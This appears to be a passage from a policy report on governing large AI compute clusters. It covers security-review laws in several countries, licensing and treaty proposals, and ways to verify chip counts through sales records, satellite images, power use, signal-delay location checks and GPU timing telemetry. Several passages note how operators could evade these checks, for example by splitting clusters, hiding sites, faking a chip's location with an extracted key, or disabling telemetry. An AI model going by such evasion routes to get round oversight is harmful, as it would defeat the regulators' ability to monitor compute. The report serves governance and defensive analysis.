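The EU's AI Act partly fills this gap. Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer keeps this duty when it copies the model to a rented site. The European Commission has been able to enforce the duty since August 2026. However, the act doesn't define "adequate" in detail, and a developer doesn't have to show that a new cluster meets the standard before using it. California's SB 53 also applies to developers, requiring large AI companies to publish how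 they protect unreleased weights.

The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would mainly help the EU build more data centres. The Commission proposed it on 3 June 2026, and it was still under negotiation in December. The aim is to triple data-centre capacity within five to seven years, partly through simpler permits and special zones for faster construction, according to Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026).

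The proposal would also create four assurance levels for cloud services bought by public bodies. Providers at the top two levels would need to have EU-based staff, keep data in the EU and be free from control by non-EU countries, according to IT Pro's *New EU cloud sovereignty laws could lock British firms out*. Irion's *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026) argues that the Commission is treating dependence on foreign providers as if it were an information-security problem. The criticism has some force, since a European provider can also leave its partition keys unset.

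The European Parliament's two lead negotiators want to extend the assessments to private companies in critical sectors, as part of their NIS2 duties. Their draft, quoted in techUK's *European Parliament CADA Draft Report Launched by Rapporteurs*, would let a provider keep critical and ordinary work on the same infrastructure if it had effective "technical, organisational or contractual segregation". Contractual segregation is a weak option because a contract can't stop a program from escaping its container.

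### The United Kingdom and Singapore

The UK's cybersecurity regulations have so far not covered data centres. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend them to data centres of at least 1 megawatt, or at least 10 megawatts if a company runs them only for itself, with the communications regulator Ofcom in charge. Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* gives these thresholds. At 1.8 kilowatts per accelerator, as in Meta's cluster, 1 megawatt can power about 550 accelerators and 10 megawatts about 5,500. The bill would therefore cover many private training clusters that NIS2's data-centre category leaves out.

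The bill had reached its final stages in the House of Lords by September. The government tabled another amendment, on AI-related cyber incidents, on 19 October, and techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* still described it as a bill in early November. Mondaq's *Data And Cyber School* (2026) reports that the bill would also let regulators impose duties on critical suppliers. *UK gov floats new essential services measures* (Woollacott, 2026) reports a further proposal that could ban essential services from buying from risky vendors. The bill counts data centres as essential services, so such a ban could block a delivery of servers or network cards.

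Singapore will license large data centres under the Digital Infrastructure Bill, which its parliament passed on 7 October 2026. The Straits Times' *Major data centres to meet stricter security, resilience rules* reports that the law applies to data centres that need at least 10 megawatts or earn an average of at least 100 million Singapore dollars a year from local users. These make up about two-thirds of the country's 70 data centres. Licence holders will have to meet requirements for physical security and for recovery from faults, including wrongly configured systems. Changes to another law will require most of them to report cyber incidents.

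A Singapore data centre that expanded from 9 to 11 megawatts would come under the licence. But the reported requirements are about keeping services running, and they don't include checking each new node's firmware or the barriers between tenants.

### China

China comes closest to requiring a security review before an operator adds machines. Operators of critical information infrastructure must apply for a cybersecurity review if equipment they want to buy could affect national security. The rules, in force since 2022, list high-performance computers and servers. Reviewers consider whether the equipment could let someone control or disrupt the system, and whether a foreign government could cut off the supply.

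In May 2023, China's internet regulator announced that products from the US memory maker Micron had failed a review and told critical operators to stop buying them. Such reviews mainly cover the supplier and the national interest. They apply only to operators the government has designated as critical, so a private AI company that isn't on the list can buy the same servers without a review.

A separate Chinese scheme grades computer systems by the harm a failure would cause. Operators of systems at level three or above must have them tested every year, so a test may come long after new nodes have joined. Chinese authorities also influence which accelerators operators can install. Reuters reported in November 2025, citing unnamed sources, that the authorities had told state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips.

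### The position in December 2026

| Rule | Status | Trigger | Who decides | Does it examine cluster security? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US cluster reports (Order 14110) | Repealed in January 2025 | Owning or building a very large cluster | Nobody, because companies only had to report | No |
| US export licences | In force, with new rules since 19 November | Chips going to certain countries or customers | BIS | No, mainly customers and destinations |
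| Chip Security Act | Not yet law on 4 December | Advanced chips sent abroad | Commerce Department | No, only the chips' location |
| US equipment bans | In force | Federal purchases and contracts | Federal agencies | No, only the maker |
| FedRAMP | In force | Federal use of a cloud service | Federal agencies | Yes, for that service |
| Texas grid pause | No public sign of an end by 28 November | New connections of 75 megawatts or more | ERCOT and the state utility commission | No |
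| NIS2 | In force through national laws | Selling data-centre or cloud services | National regulators | Yes, but without approval in advance |
| EU AI Act | In force | Providing a model with systemic risk | European Commission | Yes, but without approval in advance |
| EU Cloud and AI Development Act | Proposed | Public cloud contracts | Public buyers, under EU rules | Partly |
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Bill in late stages in early November | Running a data centre above a size limit | Ofcom | Yes, once in force |
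| Singapore's data-centre licence | Passed on 7 October | Size or revenue | Singapore's digital regulator | Partly, with a focus on keeping services running |
| China's cybersecurity review | In force | Critical operators' purchases that could affect national security | China's internet regulator | Mainly the equipment and its supplier |

No US, EU or UK rule in force sets a general requirement for a security review of the cluster before commercial expansion. FedRAMP and the Chinese review impose this requirement only for particular customers or operators.

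### How other permits can have the same effect

An authority that can refuse land, power or chips can also require evidence of security as a condition of approval. Export licences suit this well because they can apply to each shipment, so BIS could require proof of attestation or a recent test of isolation before the next delivery. Planning permission is less suitable because it is usually granted only once for each building. A grid operator has little expertise in firmware and would have to rely on someone else's certificate.

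Even a permit that has nothing to do with security gives the operator time for its own checks. But this helps only if the checks continue during the wait. Suppose that grid approval is ten weeks late while 1,000 nodes a week go into storage. If a team that can check 800 nodes a week starts only when the power comes on, it needs

10,000 ÷ 800 = 12.5 weeks

to clear the backlog, and customers who have already waited ten weeks will want their machines immediately. An operator could avoid this by checking nodes in small batches on whatever power it already has.

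Strict permit rules can also push developers to add capacity in ways that don't require a permit. A developer that can't get a grid connection may build its own power plant or rent nodes from a neocloud. It can also replace old accelerators with faster ones in a hall that already has power. This can bring thousands of unfamiliar machines into a cluster without changing its address, owner or electricity use, so neither the planning authority nor the grid operator receives a new application.

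## Should outsiders approve large additions, and could they check them?

Few laws require an outside security check before a commercial cluster grows, and proposed remedies range from voluntary promises to an international treaty. Many supporters of these proposals worry less about stolen weights or tampered firmware than about AI becoming too capable too quickly. So their rules would require counting accelerators or limit what companies do with them, but often wouldn't require checking how well an operator protects them.

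### Five positions

The lightest approach leaves the decision to the company. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown in 2026, saying "whoever wins AI wins". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants laws but argues that companies should voluntarily set common standards in the meantime. He wants each frontier company to give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to check whether it follows its stated practices, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to do this. These evaluators might notice a badly secured cluster, but their role is to verify and report, so they couldn't stop its expansion.

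A government can go further by attaching security conditions to something the company wants, such as public money, land or chips. The US did this in May 2025, when it agreed to large chip exports to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* says the deals included strict security and reporting requirements for selected users. Nevo's proposal for government-funded SL5 pilot sites would attach similar conditions to public money. Such conditions don't affect a company that builds at home with its own money on private land.

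Registration would cover every large operator without making any of them wait for permission. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) describes a registry in which owners tell a central regulator which AI chips they have and where, and update the entry after every sale. Recent legislation is narrower. KALW's *Governor Newsom signs bundle of data center regulations* (2026) reports that California will set up a registry process for data-centre operators. The National Law Review's *California Enacts Comprehensive Regulatory Framework for Data Centers* lists size, electrical capacity, and energy and water use among the things operators will have to report, but mentions neither accelerator counts nor cluster security. A bill in Congress, H.R. 9183, would require yearly environmental reports from AI data centres above 50 megawatts. It would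 treat a connected group of facilities as one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026).

Licensing requires an operator to get permission before exceeding a threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI hardware, two of which combine licences with an upper limit. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, would require a licence above 10^17 operations per second and prohibit anything above 10^19. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* sets both thresholds ten times higher.

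The most detailed text on international limits comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers argue that AI much more capable than people could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require written approval from both countries' inspectors for runs above 10^22. Any cluster faster than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. A single 72-GPU NVIDIA rack exceeds that limit, so the treaty would cover almost every addition to a shared cluster. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist yet.

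The best-known calls to slow AI in 2026 were about the pace of progress, not the number of accelerators. In July, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support international work on "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). They didn't ask for a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*). *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) calls for companies to improve their models more slowly. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) emphasises how carefully developers train models and whether they hold them back when something looks wrong. Amodei also supports keeping advanced chips from China, which would limit only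 a rival's capacity.

### How large is large?

The number of chips needed to reach a threshold in operations per second depends on which operations count. Aguirre's upper threshold of 10^20, also used in the repealed US reporting rule, takes about 101,000 H100s to reach with 16-bit numbers but only about 50,500 with 8-bit numbers, which the chip handles about twice as fast. A company with 70,000 H100s could therefore truthfully claim to be above or below the threshold. These figures use the H100's "dense" speed of 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, at which the chip carries out every multiplication. Advertisements often give a figure twice as high, which assumes the chip can skip some multiplications.

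| Threshold (operations per second) | What happens above it | H100s at 16 bits | H100s at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^17 (Miotti) | Licence needed | 101 | 51 |
| 10^18 (Aguirre) | Licence needed | 1,010 | 505 |
| 10^19 (Miotti) | Prohibited | 10,100 | 5,050 |
| 10^20 (Aguirre) | Prohibited | 101,000 | 50,500 |

Colossus 2 is already far above Aguirre's upper threshold, so his limit would force some existing sites to shrink or split up.

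A simple solution to the precision problem is to use total processing performance, the measure in US export rules, which gives an H100 almost the same score at 8 bits as at 16. Scher and colleagues include this measure in their treaty.

Defining a cluster is harder. An operator could put 60,000 H100s in each of two data centres and keep both below 10^20 operations per second at 16 bits. If it later joined them with fast fibre, it would have a cluster of 120,000 chips, above the threshold, without buying any more. The repealed US rule would have missed this because it counted only machines in one data centre. Scher and colleagues count chips together if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers exceed 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work together over any network. This definition would cover the joined data centres, but it could also count the machines of unrelated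 companies in one colocation building as a single cluster.

A rule that covers only large additions would encourage operators to make many small ones. The regulator should therefore look at the cluster's total after each addition, and could ask for a new declaration whenever the total has grown by 25%. A site that doubles in seven months would then file one about every

7 × ln(1.25) ÷ ln(2) ≈ 2.3 months.

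Any fixed threshold also becomes outdated as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a threshold of 100,000 H100s would have to fall to about 11,000 after two years and 1,200 after four to cover the same capability. This is a serious problem for a rule meant to prevent dangerous models, but less so for a rule about security, because the clusters most worth attacking will probably still be among the largest.

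Even MIRI's very low limit would leave some banned training possible in an unmonitored server room. A secret run of 10^24 operations would be impractical, since 16 H100s would need two years at full speed, or four at a more realistic half speed. But the treaty also bans further training of existing models above 10^23 operations, and the same chips could perform that many in about five months at half speed.

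### Secrecy, power, competition and cost

The table compares how the five positions would work in practice. It is a judgement, not a summary of any one source.

| Position | What outsiders learn | Who gains power | Effect on competition | Main cost | Easiest way around it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company discretion | Only what the company chooses to share | Company executives | Careful companies may fall behind | Harm that falls on other people | Dropping the promise |
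| Conditions on money, land or exports | Security evidence | The agency that grants the benefit | Only applicants carry the burden | Tests and reports | Using private money and land |
| Registration | Location, size and owner | The regulator, slightly | Little, if everyone registers | Keeping records | Leaving out a site |
| Licensing | Plans for new capacity | The regulator and existing licence holders | Newcomers have to wait | Delay | Splitting a cluster |
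| International limits | Training code, data and models | The US and China | Rivals stop together, if the treaty holds | Lost benefits of better AI | Hiding a site |

Companies keep their capacity secret partly because it can reveal their plans. But the size of a large site is hard to hide, and Epoch AI already publishes estimates for many of them. The names of owners and tenants are often harder to find out. A regulator needs those names to know who is responsible for a cluster, but it doesn't have to publish them. The treaty would require much more disclosure, since developers would have to show inspectors their training code and data and provide copies of their models on request. Scher and colleagues accept that this could leak sensitive information.

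Licensing can protect large companies that already hold licences from competition by newcomers. Alberto quotes a broader accusation from China's *Global Times*, that Amodei's plan is an attempt to hold back China through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Published criteria, a deadline for decisions and a right of appeal would reduce the advantage of existing licence holders at home, but they wouldn't address the newspaper's objection.

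The treaty would concentrate power on a larger scale, since the United States and China would initially be the only members of its governing council. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse the power to monitor training and track researchers, but argue that the alternative is worse because between one and ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence. Anyone who doubts that superintelligence is close has much less reason to accept the treaty's powers. But voluntary standards also concentrate power, because a few executives decide about risks that tenants and the public share.

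Competition is the main argument against acting alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would gain from restraint but each participant does better by ignoring it. According to Fortune (2026), the employees who signed the July letter want a way to verify a slowdown and apply the same rules to every company at once. Their critics fear that a pause would help China. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

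This argument is much weaker against a security review, which doesn't have to cause a long delay. Making 100,000 finished accelerators wait 30 days would waste 72 million accelerator-hours, but outside reviewers could avoid most of that by approving designs in advance, as an internal security team can.

Compulsory registration seems the easiest of the stricter options to justify, because it costs little and any later rule would need the same information. Outside approval is reasonable for the few clusters that hold the most valuable models, since theft of those models could harm people who have no contract with the operator. Approval should depend on evidence about isolation, firmware and admission, which none of the four thresholds in the table measures. The case for a ban rests on claims about the danger of future AI, so even a perfect security inspection wouldn't settle whether one is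 justified.

### Sales records and inspections

Registration works only if someone can check the declarations. Sales records are a good place to start because few companies make the important parts. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and that only three companies make high-bandwidth memory. A regulator could compare the chips that left the factories with those owners declared.

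Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or about 78%, to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work would explain most of the rest but leave about a million unaccounted for, enough for ten hidden clusters of 100,000 chips each. Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. Epoch AI's list of data centres, which concentrates on the largest sites, covers only 15% of the chips.

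Inspectors can count the machines at a declared site and compare serial numbers with the register. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) suggests that inspectors also visit during construction to check that the building has no hidden rooms for undeclared machines. They could also request records from suppliers of other specialised data-centre equipment, since a hidden cluster needs more than chips.

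Inspecting an undeclared site is politically harder. Under the MIRI draft, the treaty's governing council must approve such inspections unanimously, which seems to let the United States or China block a visit to its own territory. Scher and colleagues expect each country to use its own intelligence services as well, which would help to find a suspicious building but wouldn't give inspectors access to it.

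### Satellite images

Large data centres are visible from above mainly because of their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how this signal fades with size.

| Size in H100s | Power | Typical cooling equipment | Where else it is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Much larger buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
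| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small outdoor units | Many ordinary commercial buildings |

The smallest of these facilities fits in a 12-metre container. In the one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. They acknowledge that one study can't establish how small a site intelligence agencies could find. They also warn that a state might succeed in hiding a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

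More efficient chips make the undetectable sites more powerful. Ten megawatts can power roughly 5,500 GB200s at Meta's figure of 1.8 kilowatts each, and together these are as fast as about 14,000 H100s. Satellites could also miss an operator replacing old accelerators in an existing hall.

### What a power reading shows

An inspector who knows how much power a site uses can estimate its number of accelerators. Suppose that it uses 100 megawatts and that each accelerator needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the processors, networks and cooling. The site then has about

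100,000 kW ÷ 1.4 kW ≈ 71,000 accelerators.

The result is sensitive to the assumption.

| Assumed power per accelerator | Accelerators in 100 MW |
|---|---|
| 1.0 kW | 100,000 |
| 1.4 kW | 71,000 |
| 1.8 kW | 56,000 |
| 2.2 kW | 45,000 |

The type of chip matters as much as the number. The electricity meter shows 100 megawatts whether the site has 71,000 H100s or 56,000 GB200s. The H100s have a total speed of about 0.7 × 10^20 operations per second, below Aguirre's upper threshold, while the GB200s total about 1.4 × 10^20, well above it.

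Estimating the power use adds another error. Epoch AI's usual margin is a factor of 1.4, so a site that outsiders put at 100 megawatts could easily use anywhere from 71 to 140 megawatts. At 1.4 kilowatts per accelerator, that means between 51,000 and 100,000 accelerators.

A utility's records are more accurate, but they leave out electricity that the site generates itself and don't show what the electricity is for. Data centres use power steadily day and night, but so do smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the country, some using up to 500 megawatts. Power records are therefore better for checking a declared site than for finding a hidden one. If an operator declares 20,000 accelerators and uses 100 megawatts, that is 5 kilowatts each, which is more than an accelerator needs, and an inspector should ask what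 the rest of the power is for.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

Location checks, which the Chip Security Act could require for exported chips, can use the fact that signals take time to travel. As in attestation, a server sends the chip a fresh random number and the chip returns it signed, but here the server is in a known place and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most

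200 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,000 kilometres away.

If a chip answers a server in Singapore faster than a signal could travel to Hong Kong and back, about 2,600 kilometres each way, the chip can't be in Hong Kong. Network delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not nearer. A chip that is where its owner says it is may therefore fail the test if its connection is slow, so the regulator needs several servers in different places to avoid false accusations.

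The method can show that a chip is still in roughly the right region, which is useful for export controls. It can't show which building the chip is in, or whether the operator has linked it to a larger cluster next door. Someone who extracts the chip's key could also answer from a different machine near the server. The chip also needs firmware that supports the test. Scher and colleagues point out that owners could refuse to install such updates, and give this as one reason for inspectors to find existing chips physically.

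### What the telemetry study measured

Telemetry is measurement data that a machine sends to a remote observer. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) examines whether an outsider could tell that a GPU was busy without trusting its owner, firmware or built-in counters. The outsider sends the GPU a task and times the answer, which takes longer if the GPU is working on something else.

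The researchers tried four kinds of task:

- a search for an input whose hash falls below a set value, which many parts of the GPU can work on at once;
- a chain of calculations that the GPU has to do in order;
- multiplication of large matrices, which uses the same circuits as most AI work;
- calculations that keep reading random parts of a large block of data in the GPU's own memory.

They tested these on T4 GPUs, which are older and smaller, and on H100s, with and without language models running at the same time. The language models delayed the answers, and larger models generally delayed them more. The delay also depended on which circuits the model and the task both needed, so a combination of tasks could help indicate what kind of work a GPU is doing.

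The memory test gave the clearest result. The researchers filled 60 gigabytes of an H100's memory with random data. When they moved this data to the server's main memory, answers took over 350 milliseconds longer, which made the two cases easy to distinguish. A language model with 72 billion parameters was too big to fit beside the data, so it pushed some of the data out and noticeably slowed the answers.

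This test used little extra power because it ran only at random moments, up to two minutes apart. But it takes up three quarters of an H100's 80 gigabytes of memory, leaving only 20 gigabytes for the customer. It would therefore be more useful for confirming that a GPU an operator has declared idle is idle than for monitoring one in normal use. The other three tests ran continuously, used more power and slowed the language models' output.

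Monfared and colleagues didn't measure how often their tests would raise a false alarm or miss a busy GPU, and both rates matter at scale. If a regulator tested each of 100,000 GPUs once a minute on average, it would run 144 million tests a day, and even a false-alarm rate of one in a million would produce 144 false alarms a day. The tests also can't prove that a GPU did a particular calculation correctly. They can distinguish one GPU model from another but not two H100s, so a regulator couldn't use them to inventory individual GPUs. They work only on GPUs connected to the observer, so they can't find a hidden cluster.

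### When the reporting channel becomes a target

A register with the location, owner, chip types and firmware versions of every large cluster would help an attacker choose targets. The treaty's technical body would be an even better target because it could request copies of trained models from many developers, so a thief who broke into it might get several companies' models at once. Scher and colleagues require strong security there and forbid inspectors from removing data or storage devices from the training facility, but the requests for copies weaken this protection.

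Telemetry creates a different risk. In Monfared and colleagues' design for the memory test, the observer's data passes from the network card straight into GPU memory by RDMA, so an outsider would have a regular connection to the memory that isolation is supposed to protect. Lava's scans found exposed monitoring tools, which suggests that not everyone would secure this connection properly. The timing can also reveal something about a customer's work, since larger models cause longer delays. Monfared and colleagues leave privacy to future work.

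A regulator can reduce these risks by collecting less. The central register could contain only the owner, a contact, the site and a rough size, while the detailed inventory stays with the operator. To detect changes made before an inspection, the regulator could ask in advance for a hash of the inventory combined with a long random number. A thief could not recover the inventory from the hash. During the visit, the inspector would recalculate the hash from the operator's copy of the inventory and the random number, and any change to the inventory would give a different result.

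Telemetry tests could run from a small machine inside the data centre that both the operator and the regulator have examined. It would need no incoming connection from the internet and could send out only the number of GPUs that passed or failed. The operator should be able to disconnect the machine if someone compromises it, but should have to report the disconnection immediately and let an inspector visit while the tests are off. Otherwise, an operator could hide what its GPUs were doing by claiming a security emergency.
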